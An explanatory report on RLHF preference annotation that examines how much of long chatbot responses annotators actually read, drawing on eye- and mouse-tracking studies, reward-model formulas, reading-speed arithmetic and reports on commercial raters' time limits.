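# How much of a long response preference annotators read, and what reward models learn from it

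## What is a preference annotator asked to do, and what is the answer used for?

Preference annotators, who are usually paid, compare two or more responses from a language model and mark the best one. After its first stage of training, a language model predicts how a text continues, and it is as likely to follow a question with more web text as with an answer. Developers train it further to turn it into an assistant, and one stage of that training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the annotators' comparisons. Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers collect comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people find it much easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one.

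### One item from start to finish

In an invented example, a tenant types, "My landlord won't return my deposit. What can I do?" The model in development produces two responses of about 500 words each. Response A opens with a useful first step, sending a dated letter, but later gives the wrong deadline for filing in small claims court. Response B opens with three sentences of sympathy and gives the correct deadline. The annotator sees the prompt and both responses on one screen and marks "A slightly better".

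The details differ between projects. For its Llama 2 model in 2023, Meta had annotators write the prompt before choosing between responses. Some scales have five points with a tie in the middle, while Anthropic's early work used eight points with no option for a tie. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the rating to a binary signal before training on it, so "slightly better" and "much better" both become "A chosen, B rejected". If several people have judged the same item, the developer combines their answers, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists as a separate step. The developer then stores the prompt and the full text of both the chosen and rejected responses.

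The developer trains a reward model on many such pairs (Meta gathered about 1.4 million for Llama 2). The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer, and it outputs a single score for a prompt and response. The language model being trained then writes new responses, the reward model scores them in the annotator's place, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards responses that score high. No annotator looks at the new responses, so nobody checks the effect of any tendency the reward model has learned from the tenant's item and others like it.

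Developers collect preferences repeatedly because a reward model loses accuracy on text unlike its training data. Each time, they give annotators responses from the newest version of the language model. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly deliveries, and puts the price of a smaller contract at around $500,000.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

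P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the complete texts of the two responses, and r(x, A) is the score of A as a response to x. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them.

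The scores are unknown at the start, and training finds them. For each stored pair the developer computes

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

with log the natural logarithm. If the chosen response already leads by two points the loss is 0.13; if it trails by two points the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, usually in a single pass through the data, so that the average loss falls. This amounts to making the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. In the standard design the score comes from the network's internal state at the last token of the response (a token is a word or a piece of one), after the network has processed everything before it.

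Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the same stored pairs, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Its loss replaces each score with a multiple of the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the whole response, divided by the probability that a frozen copy from before this training assigns to it.

### What the label covers

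All of these formulas take complete texts. In the tenant's item, the choice counts for all 500 words of A, including the wrong deadline, and against all 500 words of B. If the annotator had decided after the first paragraphs and never reached the deadline, the stored pair would be the same, because it doesn't record where she stopped reading. Training therefore assumes that a choice between two responses is a judgement on both of them from beginning to end, though developers rarely state this assumption.

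Public voting records have the same gap. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a site backed by the French government where people compare chatbots' answers. The record shows whether a vote came after one exchange or several, but the paper notes that this does not show how carefully anyone read. The gap matters because annotators often leave much of a long response unread, especially near the end.

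The *opening* is the part of a response that an annotator reads before deciding, and the *tail* is the rest. The opening of response A may be two sentences for one annotator and the whole text for another, in which case there is no tail. *Skimming* is moving through a text quickly, looking at some words (headings, bold type, the first line of a paragraph) and passing over the rest. *Word coverage* is the share of a text's words on which the reader's gaze or mouse rested long enough to count as reading, by a threshold the researcher sets. Coverage alone does not show which words a reader missed. Someone who reads the first 60% of a response closely and stops has the same coverage as someone who skims all of it and catches six words in ten, but only the second could have noticed the deadline.

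### How noisy the labels are

Labels are unreliable even when annotators read every word. The usual measure of reliability is inter-annotator agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators each pick A half the time, we would expect them to agree on half the items without reading anything, so an observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6. Fleiss's kappa corrects for chance agreement among more than two annotators.

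Agreement of about 80% is a good result for this kind of work. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, reports roughly that figure for people who judged pairs of responses to 300 prompts, and cites a range of 60% to 75% for comparison. The remaining disagreement is partly a matter of taste. One careful annotator wants sympathy first and another wants the letter. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) concludes from its own modest agreement figures that some of the qualities its annotators rated were inherently ambiguous or subjective.

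Asking the same person twice removes differences of taste between people as a source of disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, participants compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, side by side, on a five-point scale. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had originally rated that response "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had rated it "slightly better". The researchers judged the slight preferences too inconsistent and excluded them from their tests of reward models.

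With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 77%, even if the comparisons were independent. They were not, because they came from just ten people, so the uncertainty is larger. A switch to "about the same" also counts as a miss, so some of the 24 misses may not be reversals. But the conditions favored a high rate, because people judged answers to their own questions and the researchers had picked pairs that differed in substance.

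Suppose an annotator picks the response she really prefers with probability p, independently each time. She then makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. A repeat rate of 68% is therefore what we would see if a fifth of all labels contradicted the annotator's own preferences. This estimate is rough because it treats every pair as equally hard and ignores ties, but errors at that rate would limit how well any reward model could predict the labels.

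A careful reader may change her mind because the responses are often close in quality. As Llama 2 improved from batch to batch, Meta's annotators marked many more pairs "negligibly better" or "unsure". Annotators' standards also drift over a long labelling session. The repeat test didn't record which parts of the responses people read, so some of the 24 mismatches may come from people who read different parts each time, but the labels can't show whether they did.

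In training, more data can make up for much of the noise that random annotation errors add to the scores. But if most annotators skip the same part of a response, more data from them will only repeat the omission.

### How long the responses have become

In the early years, responses were short, so annotators had little to skip. In the dialogue data that Anthropic released in 2022, Meta later counted an average of 88 tokens per response in the helpfulness part and 46 in the harmlessness part. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so the average response was a short paragraph at most. Meta's own responses for Llama 2 were longer, growing from an average of 159 tokens in the first of 14 batches to 259 in the last.

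*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares the length of chatbot responses in three collections of ordinary conversations, all measured with Llama 2's tokenizer. The mean response is 216 tokens in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which dates from 2023, 520 in WildChat, and 1,115 in the paper's own collection, which runs from April 2023 to October 2025. The last figure probably exaggerates the growth, because it comes from chats that users chose to share publicly, and people may well share the more elaborate ones. Almost two fifths of those conversations are also not in English, and Llama 2's tokenizer splits languages such as Japanese into many more tokens. The mean also varies widely between products, from 573 tokens for Perplexity to 1,230 for ChatGPT.

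Token counts also mislead because many models of 2025 and 2026 write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the annotator may never see it. Epoch AI, a research institute, noted in 2025 that responses to benchmark questions were getting longer. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that length grew about 2.2 times a year for models without such reasoning and 5 times a year for models with it. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that output had almost tripled in length, mostly because of reasoning tokens.

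The number of words in the visible answer is the better measure of an annotator's task, and it has grown too, though less dramatically. In *Search Arena* (2025), where people voted on answers from models with web search, responses averaged 168 words for factual lookups, 393 for requests for analysis and 423 for creative requests. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compares texts by models from different years and finds a sharp rise in words per text for the 2026 models. Specialist questions get the longest answers. On the legal research tasks in *Legal Research Bench* (2026), model averages ranged from about 350 to 2,320 words, while the experts' reference answers averaged 536. Much of the extra length was headings, background and undisputed steps, the sort of text a hurried reader would skip.

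An annotator comparing two 400-word answers has 800 words to read for one choice, and two of the longest legal answers total more than 4,600 words. Some developers now encourage shorter answers during training. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adds a bonus for concise answers, and *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, applies a penalty that grows with length.

### Where people still write the labels

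AI models now write many of the labels that human annotators once wrote, most obviously because they cost less. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. AI labels are also more uniform. In *TaP*'s test, AI annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, though they would agree just as often if they all shared a mistake. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI-written data has low noise and high bias. But the bias in human data may not be low if annotators as a group neglect the ends of responses.

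Developers have gone furthest in replacing annotators where AI models are plainly reliable or a program can check the answer. For mathematics, a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one without an annotator. For open-ended requests like the tenant's, published recipes mix human and AI labels. The reward model of *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) learned from 82,000 pairs, some from NVIDIA's human-annotated HelpSteer datasets and some generated by models. Its successor uses an AI judge, a language model that reasons about two responses before scoring them, trained with the HelpSteer3 method. The data for that stage of training also include part of a public set of 140,000 votes from Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers. *Rufus-Air* collected no new human labels and took its scores from a reward model published by others.

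According to Lambert, the leading companies have not made public the balance of human and AI labels in their latest models, but they still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. He also knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data together with the methods they used to collect it, so outsiders have to run their own experiments to study how annotators read.

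An AI judge processes every token of both responses, though it may not give each token equal weight. If developers trained the judge on human choices, those choices still shape its scores, including any that annotators made without reading both responses in full.

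## How much of each response do annotators read?

Several research teams have recorded how people read chatbot responses they had to judge, and three report which parts people looked at. In the study closest to ordinary annotation work, annotators' mouse pointers rested on 55% of the words in the responses. The annotators may still have taken in the other 45%, because careful readers also pass over about half the words in a text. But the skipped words clustered near the ends of responses, which is better evidence that annotators stop early.

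That study is *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), by de Langis, Walker and colleagues at the University of Minnesota, whose dataset is called PreferRead. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) tracked people's eye movements in a laboratory as they rated short responses one at a time. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used webcams and mouse records to track people who questioned chatbots from their own computers. Its dataset is called IFLLM.

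| | de Langis and colleagues | Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | PreferRead | OASST-ETC | IFLLM |
| People | 300 paid online workers | 24 people in a laboratory | 59 paid online workers |
| Recording | Mouse over blurred text | Eye tracker | Webcam gaze and mouse |
| Responses | About 136 words on average, 338 at most | 58 words on average | Live answers, some long enough to need scrolling |
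| Display | Two side by side | One at a time | Two side by side, or one alone |
| Main finding | 55% of words covered, with most skipping near the end | 51% of words without a fixation | Most attention on the early part |

### What counts as reading a word

A reader's eyes rest on one spot in a line for a moment (a fixation), then jump to the next (a saccade), and take in text only during fixations. An eye tracker estimates many times a second where on the screen the eyes are pointing. Software then assigns each fixation to the nearest word and counts any word without a fixation as skipped.

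People normally skip many words when they read. In *Eye Movement Patterns in Natural Reading*, a study of people reading a novel, monolinguals skipped 52.0% of words on the first pass, and bilinguals reading in their first language skipped 52.3%. Readers go back to some of those words later, so the share they never look at is smaller. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) notes that people skip less when a text is difficult or their command of the language is weaker, so a high skip rate can simply mean that the reading was easy.

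A reader may still take in a word she skips, since she can often make out a short word beside the one she is looking at or guess it from context. *Lexical Processing Strongly Affects Reading Times But Not Skipping During Natural Reading* analyzed three large datasets and found that a word's length and its distance from the previous fixation explained skipping far better than how hard the word was to process. Scattered skips, mostly of words like "of" and "the", are therefore weak evidence of how carefully someone read a text. A long run of skipped words at the end is harder to explain this way, since there is no reason for short words to be much more common there.

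Mouse tracking is a cheaper substitute for eye tracking, and *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025) used it with online participants. The paper describes a screen of blurred text in which only a small area around the pointer is sharp. The reader moves the pointer along the lines while software logs how long it stays on each word. The resulting reading times correlate strongly with those from eye tracking.

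That correlation means the two methods largely agree on which words and texts take people longer, but they could still give different coverage. The sharp area can also show words next to the pointer, and a reader may take those in without the software counting them.

### Coverage with two responses side by side

De Langis and colleagues drew 1,000 items at random from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 dialogue data, after leaving out the longest tenth. The chosen responses averaged 142 words, the rejected ones 130 and the prompts 84. They recruited 300 native English speakers through Prolific, a site for recruiting paid study participants. Each person received $3 for a short tutorial and ten items, and three people judged each item. The researchers told participants to read as normally as possible and to read both responses carefully before deciding which was more helpful.

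A word counted as covered if the pointer rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds. On average, annotators covered 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of the words in the prompts. These averages exclude the 1.9% of trials in which annotators covered less than a tenth of the text, some of which may have been accidental clicks. Including those trials would have lowered the averages by about one percentage point at most.

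Measured coverage depends heavily on the threshold. Someone who moved the pointer steadily along the lines at 400 words per minute would spend 150 milliseconds on an average word. She could see the whole text and still get credit only for the longer words. Since readers of a novel fixate on only about 48% of words on the first pass, coverage of 55% is compatible with careful reading from beginning to end. Mouse and eye measurements are too different to support a stronger conclusion.

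### Where the skipped words were

De Langis and colleagues found that annotators rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response, apart from the label "Assistant:". Annotators skipped more often as the response went on, and the rise was sharper in rejected responses. The researchers concluded that people often make up their minds partway through. Ordinary word skipping depends mainly on features of the individual words, so it would not produce this pattern.

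The paper also reports that annotators skipped an average of 21.71 "words" in rejected responses and 15.63 in chosen ones, but it does not explain how it counted them. These can't be all the words without coverage. If 45% of each response lacked coverage, that would be about 58 words in an average rejected response and 64 in an average chosen one. Read as percentages, the figures would imply coverage of roughly 80%, which doesn't fit the 45% figure either.

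The figures may instead be counts of the words that the pointer never touched, or of the words after the last one an annotator covered. They would then equal about 17% of the average length of a rejected response and 11% of that of a chosen one. On either interpretation, the annotators left about a seventh of the text unread, which is much less than 45%. This average could hide large differences, with many annotators finishing every response and others stopping halfway. The researchers have released their data, so anyone could check how they calculated the figures.

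Whatever the unit, annotators skipped more of the rejected responses even though these were slightly shorter.

### Going back

In 54% of trials, the annotator returned to the prompt or a response after moving on to another section. De Langis and colleagues ignored visits of less than a second, to leave out accidental mouse movements. Annotators went back to the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials, to the prompt in 26.1% and to the rejected response in 25.4%. Among those who re-read anything, 74.0% finished on the chosen response, perhaps as a last check before submitting.

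Still, most routes were short. Going through the prompt and both responses once takes two moves, and the average was 2.47. About 18% of annotators moved back and forth between the two responses.

Re-reading may explain part of the difference in skipping. An annotator who skims both responses, settles on one and then checks it again will read more of its words. If this happens often, annotators may have read the two responses more evenly the first time than they did in total.

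### Do annotators who read less disagree more?

Coverage was almost the same for pairs of annotators who agreed (58%) and pairs who disagreed (57%). De Langis and colleagues infer that skimming does not necessarily harm label quality, but this is weak evidence because agreement was low overall. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.25. For a choice between two responses, that corresponds to two annotators agreeing about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed. Many of the pairs who agreed must have done so by chance, which would make any effect of careful reading harder to detect.

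Agreement between annotators is also a poor test of whether they missed something. In the tenant example from the previous section, two annotators who both stop reading before they reach the filing deadline can agree that response A is better without noticing that its deadline is wrong.

The two groups did differ in other reading habits. Annotators who agreed re-read more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the responses more often and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315. Slow reading in this setting probably has more to do with how difficult the choice is than with how careful the annotator is.

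Even annotators who made the same choice often focused on different words. For each pair of annotators, De Langis and colleagues divided the number of words both had focused on by the number that either had focused on. The result was 0.16 for pairs who agreed and 0.13 for pairs who disagreed, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Two people who each covered a random 55% of the words would score 0.38, so "focused" presumably means something stricter than "covered". The low overlap suggests that annotators can base the same choice on different parts of the text.

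### Short responses, one at a time

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used a proper eye tracker and much shorter texts. Their 24 participants all had at least a master's degree from an institution that taught mainly in English. The responses averaged 58 words and came from OASST1, a public collection of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. Participants read a prompt, read and rated two responses one at a time, and then picked the better one. They could each decline up to 15 of their 45 prompts if they felt they didn't know enough to judge them.

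These participants had little reason to abandon a response, since each was short and needed its own rating. Even so, they did not fixate on 51% of words, and the averages for the eight groups ranged only from 48% to 54%. This is another reason not to treat the 45% of uncovered words in PreferRead as text that annotators ignored.

The exact percentage depends on the equipment and software. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, had 38 students read pairs of texts averaging 65 words, one text after the other. They detected about 109 saccades per text, or 1.7 per word, of which 48 went backwards. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues detected only 0.78 fixations per word. A saccade normally leads to a new fixation, so the two figures should be fairly close. The students may have read with more effort, but different rules for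 separating fixations from saccades could also explain much of the gap.

OASST-ETC found that participants spent more time per word on rejected responses, which seems at first to contradict PreferRead. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Longer words don't explain it, because the chosen responses had longer words on average.

However, time per word does not measure how many words an annotator reads. An annotator rating a confusing response on its own will tend to work through it slowly. If she can see a second response beside it, she can give up on the confusing one and turn to the other, so she might spend a long time on each word she reads and still leave more of the confusing response unread. PreferRead does not settle whether this happened, because it reports time per word only as an average over both responses.

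Lopez-Cardona and colleagues labeled responses "chosen" or "rejected" using the original OASST1 volunteers' rankings rather than their own participants' choices. The participants agreed with those labels in only 58% of trials and preferred the "rejected" response in the other 42%. The result therefore describes how people read responses that other people had ranked low.

Some of the extra time spent on rejected responses probably comes from their wording. The researchers ran the same texts through a model that predicts reading times from words alone. It also predicted more time per word for rejected responses, though the difference was only a little over half as large as in the human data. When they kept only the responses that three participants had read, the human difference remained but the predicted one was no longer significant.

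### Longer responses in live chats

For the IFLLM dataset, Chang and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and had them choose topics they wanted to know more about and ask their own questions. Each worker asked at least three questions per topic and spent at least 90 seconds doing so. Four chatbots, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o Mini, provided the answers. Workers saw two responses side by side for 695 of the 1,336 questions and one response for the rest. The website recorded the mouse position and a webcam-based estimate of where the worker was looking about ten times a second.

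On average, workers focused most on the early part of a response. This tendency was strongest in long responses and weakest in short ones, where workers soon reached the end and reread the text. Workers also advanced more slowly through long responses, but this is partly a result of how the researchers measured time. The researchers rescaled every session to the same length, and a session included marking the preference and typing the next question. These tasks take up a larger share of the session when the response is short, so workers would seem to finish short responses earlier even if they read everything at the same pace.

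The layout also seemed to affect how workers read. In the right-hand response, they focused mostly on the opening words. In the left-hand response, they focused on the end of the first line and the beginnings of the next few lines, and they moved through it faster. Chang and colleagues conclude that the interface changes where people look.

Some of this may have a technical explanation. Lines in the left response end near the middle of the screen, and lines in the right response start there, so webcam gaze estimates that err towards the center would produce a similar pattern. The difference in speed could also mean that people tended to read the left response first, which would put it ahead when both responses are timed from the same start.

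Individual workers differed far more than the averages suggest. When Chang and colleagues grouped the gaze records by shape, they found that some workers read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and then returned to earlier text, and some barely read the response at all. This last group remained even though the researchers had already removed the workers they trusted least. They had set minimums for how much of a worker's recorded gaze fell on the responses and how far into the responses it reached, and 39 of the original 83 workers missed at least one. They then read the workers' summaries of their conversations and excluded 24 people whose summaries were weak or noncommittal.

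### Predicting the choice from the reading

Reading records contain information about which response a person will choose. When Chang and colleagues gave models only the question and the two responses, the models predicted the workers' choices with about 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, without training on the task, reached 53%. The text contained few obvious clues because the responses came from capable chatbots and the workers did not know the topics well.

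The researchers then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on measurements of reading such as the time spent on each response and the furthest character reached. It was right 64% of the time, compared with 63% without the webcam data and 61% without the mouse data. The mouse data was especially informative for long responses, where people had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll. The instructions had also encouraged workers to keep the mouse where they were looking, which ordinary users have no reason to do.

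The 64% accuracy is probably somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measurements by training on all the data, including the items they later used to test the forest. With every measurement included, accuracy was 61%, still better than the text-only models.

They also used the predicted choices to train eight small language models with DPO. An AI judge scored the results from 1 to 10. Predictions from the mouse data and basic text measurements raised the average score by 0.35 points, compared with 0.12 for predictions from text alone and 0.11 for the workers' actual choices. Only the predictions came with a confidence level that the training method could use, so these scores don't show that mouse movements are better evidence of preference than the choices themselves. Adding the webcam data made the predictions more accurate but cut the gain to 0.19.

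### Does reading further make people prefer a response?

In IFLLM, the further a worker had read into the right-hand response, the more likely the forest was to predict that she preferred it. The effect flattened out for workers who had read very little or nearly everything. In PreferRead, annotators similarly skipped less of the responses they chose. Neither result shows whether the reading or the preference came first.

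Preference can affect reading. Chang and colleagues suggest that people tend to finish a response they like, and de Langis and colleagues suspect that annotators recognize a weak response early and stop. But reading can also affect preference, because an annotator can't credit a good point she never reached. In the tenant's item, she might tire of the three sentences of sympathy at the start of response B and turn to A before reaching the correct deadline, which might have changed her mind.

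The two effects can reinforce each other within a single decision. If the opening makes the annotator slightly prefer one response, she may read more of it and find reasons to prefer it more strongly. Reading further could also count against a response, because if she finishes A, she may notice the wrong deadline.

People also pay more attention to the option they choose when they compare images, which have no ending to leave unread. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), 30 people made 1,800 choices between AI-generated images. Their gaze shifted towards the image they were about to choose about one second before they decided. They also looked at that image for longer and returned to it more often, and gaze alone predicted the choice 68% of the time. Some of the extra attention people give a chosen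 response is therefore probably part of choosing, and would occur even if they had read both responses in full.

To separate the two effects, researchers would have to control how far people read, for instance by hiding the end of randomly selected responses. None of the text studies did this.

### What nobody has measured

No published study has recorded how commercial annotators read when they compare responses of 1,000 words or more. The longest response in PreferRead had 338 words, while some models now average more than 2,000 on legal research questions. Commercial annotators may also read differently from people doing ten items for a university. They have more training and may face stricter checks, but they work much longer sessions. The participants in these studies also knew researchers were recording them, which probably made them more careful than usual.

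The blurred screen in PreferRead slows people down, as some complained in a pilot survey, and this may encourage them to stop early. It also prevents them from glancing ahead at headings and bullet points to decide what to read. However, others in the pilot said that seeing only a little text at a time helped them focus.

For long responses, the most important unknown is whether annotators stop after a certain share of the text or after a certain number of words. PreferRead's reported results can't distinguish the two, because they plot skipping against relative position in each response. Suppose its annotators left the last seventh of an average 136-word response unread, stopping after about 117 words. With a 1,000-word response, they would miss about 140 words if they always skip the last seventh, but more than 880 if they always stop after 117 words. In IFLLM, attention to long responses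 was concentrated near the start, which suggests that the unread share grows with length, but Chang and colleagues do not report how quickly.

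## How much time do annotators have, and how much would full reading take?

An average adult needs about 4.6 minutes to read a 100-word prompt and two 500-word responses once. In one study, professional annotators typically took less than 50 seconds to choose between two much shorter responses. Some contractors who rated chatbot answers for Google in 2023 had only 60 seconds, which is too little time to read two long responses properly. In 2025, one rater described a 15-minute limit, which allows full reading but leaves less time for checking facts.

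### The reading-time arithmetic

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, with most adults between 175 and 300. The average for fiction is 260 because its words are shorter.

If the prompt has p words, the responses have a and b words, and the annotator reads s words per minute, the number of minutes for one complete reading is

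t = (p + a + b) / s

At 238 words per minute, a 100-word prompt and two 500-word responses take 4.6 minutes to read. Someone at the slow end of the normal range would need 6.3 minutes, and someone at the fast end 3.7. Without the prompt, two factual answers of average length in *Search Arena* (168 words each) take 1.4 minutes, while two of the longest answers in *Legal Research Bench* take more than 19.

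By the same formula, an annotator can read 186 of the 1,100 words (17%) in 47 seconds.

Reading speeds count every word in a text, including those the reader's eyes skip, so the 4.6 minutes already allow for the ordinary skipping described in the previous section. An annotator who finishes much sooner is an unusually fast reader, or has skimmed or stopped early.

Comparing two responses may be slower than ordinary reading because annotators often reread text, as they did in 54% of trials in PreferRead. It may also be faster, because two responses to the same prompt usually share some content and the second may take less time than the first. Checking facts can take longer than reading. In the tenant's item, an annotator might need several minutes just to find the correct deadline for small claims court.

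### How long annotators take

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi et al., 2026) logged how long professional annotators spent comparing short chatbot responses. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling et al., 2024) reports how long it took to compare longer answers with the help of a reference answer. *PRD* (Li, Patel and Du, 2023) gives a time for a larger task involving five responses.

| | Reported time | Text | Work included | Pauses |
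|---|---|---|---|---|
| He, Qi and colleagues | Median 47–48 seconds per comparison, mean 56–57 | Two short responses and the conversation before them | Reading and choosing | Pauses over 30 seconds removed |
| Fan and colleagues | About 7 minutes per comparison | English responses averaging 245 words, plus a reference answer averaging 299 | Checking both responses against the reference | Rough estimate, no adjustment described |
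| Li and colleagues | 6–10 minutes per task | Five responses to one question | Rating responses, comparing pairs and writing explanations | Rough estimate, no adjustment described |

A 2025 study of long answers, which the section on interfaces covers, reports 419 seconds, or about seven minutes. At Brysbaert's average reading speed, an annotator could read about 1,660 words in that time.

### Did 47 seconds allow full reading?

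He, Qi and colleagues collected 4,200 judgements from 32 in-house annotators. The items came equally from the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's 2022 dialogue data. The researchers kept only conversations of three to five turns, to avoid overloading people. Annotators chose one of the responses or marked "neutral", and they could take a break after every ten items. The median time was 47 seconds for helpfulness and 48 for harmlessness.

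Whether this was enough depends on the length of the responses, and the available counts for this dataset differ widely. In the sample that de Langis and colleagues drew from the helpfulness part, the prompt and both responses together averaged 356 words. Reading them takes 90 seconds, so an annotator with 47 seconds would get through about half. Meta counted 88 tokens per response, or about 66 words. Two responses of that length take 33 seconds to read, which leaves 14 seconds for the earlier conversation. The typical annotator may therefore have skipped a lot or read nearly everything, depending on which count is closer to the items she saw.

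Harmlessness items took just as long, although Meta found that their responses were only about half the length, so time per item must depend on more than the amount of text. The harmlessness items may have been harder to decide, since annotators marked 44% of them "neutral", compared with 31% of the helpfulness items. Or annotators may settle into a steady pace per item, which would mean skipping more as responses get longer, but these data can't show whether they do.

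The logged times are probably too short, because the researchers removed any pause of more than 30 seconds to exclude breaks. An average reader reads 119 words in 30 seconds and needs 38 seconds for a 150-word response. If an annotator read that response without touching the mouse or keyboard, the rule would count all 38 seconds as a break. The rule therefore removes the most time from people who sit still and read long passages. The interface may have limited this problem, since it revealed the text in stages and required some activity to continue.

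The annotators may also have read more closely than usual because they expected to explain their choices. After judging, they watched replays of their sessions and explained their decisions aloud. The explanations took a median of 210 seconds per item for helpfulness and 281 for harmlessness, several times as long as the judgements.

### What the longer times include

Fan and colleagues asked annotators to extract the key points from a reference answer and look for each one in both responses. They then chose the response that covered more of the points, or declared a tie. If the paper gives lengths in words, reading an English question, its reference and two responses takes about 3.4 minutes, which leaves about half of the seven minutes for checking and rereading.

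Most comparisons involved less new text than this. The English part has about six comparisons per question, the number of pairs that four responses make, so an annotator would have seen the same reference and responses several times by the end. The pay also raises doubts about the seven-minute figure. Annotators received $2 for a question with four to six comparisons, so at seven minutes per comparison they would have earned only about $3 to $4 an hour. The figure may describe a first or difficult comparison better than an average one.

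The six to ten minutes in *PRD* cover much more than one choice. The form showed five responses to a question and GPT-4's reviews for reference, with sliders for rating each response on several qualities, buttons for comparing pairs and boxes for explanations. Even if annotators spent all their time reading the responses, they would have had only 1.2 to 2 minutes for each, enough for about 290 to 480 words.

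These differences in the work probably explain most of the gap between 47 seconds and seven minutes. None of the three papers shows how long a commercial annotator spends on two 500-word responses without a reference answer.

### Time limits for commercial raters

Companies often call their annotators raters, and some give them a fixed time for each task. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* summarizes a 2023 report by the news site Insider on Google's contractors. The contractors saw a prompt and two chatbot responses, and had between 60 seconds and several minutes to pick the better one. One rater described the problem as "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task". Some said they guessed, especially on technical subjects, because they had no time to research the answer.

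Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported that internal documents set deadlines as short as three minutes for checking an answer. In that time, raters had to consider how specific, current and coherent the answer was, and whether it was harmful or misleading. They were told to rely on what they already knew or a quick web search, and the guidelines included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". One example in the guidelines had the wrong release year for a Michael Jackson film, which was classed as a minor error. But raters also worked on topics such as medication doses and state laws, where a small error can do real damage.

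Ed Stackhouse, who worked for the contractor Appen, told Alba that an automated system flagged raters for taking too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Appen didn't respond to questions. Google also said its suppliers set the working conditions, and that some of the raters who worried about accuracy may have been judging tone or presentation instead. Stackhouse was in a public dispute over working conditions, so his account is less neutral than the documents.

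Google said the ratings helped improve its models but did not directly affect their output, so Google may have used the ratings mainly to evaluate the chatbot. The reports don't show that Google trained a reward model on choices made in 60 seconds.

In September 2025 the *Guardian* reported that the time limit for a rater at GlobalLogic, another Google contractor, had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. The responses she had to read, fact-check and rate were about 500 words long. The table below applies the different limits to a 100-word prompt and two 500-word responses, assuming the annotator reads at average speed and divides her time equally between the responses.

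| Time limit | Words she can read of each response | Time left for comparing and checking |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 69 | None |
| 3 minutes | 307 | None |
| 15 minutes | All 500 | 10.4 minutes |
| 30 minutes | All 500 | 25.4 minutes |

In the tenant's item, an annotator with 60 seconds would have time to read the sympathy at the start of response B and the advice about a letter at the start of response A. With three minutes, she might still stop before the filing deadlines. With 15 minutes, she could read everything twice and have more than five minutes left to look up the correct deadline. Halving the GlobalLogic limit would have left enough time for reading but cut the time for everything else by almost 60%.

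Many workers outside these cases also feel that their time limits are too short. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 US data workers by a union and the advocacy group TechEquity. More than half of those given an average estimated time for their tasks felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. The survey covered many kinds of data work, and a union campaigning for better conditions may reach more dissatisfied workers. Even an accurate average would be too short for many individual tasks, because some need more time than others. Whether this harms the work depends on how strictly the employer enforces the estimate.

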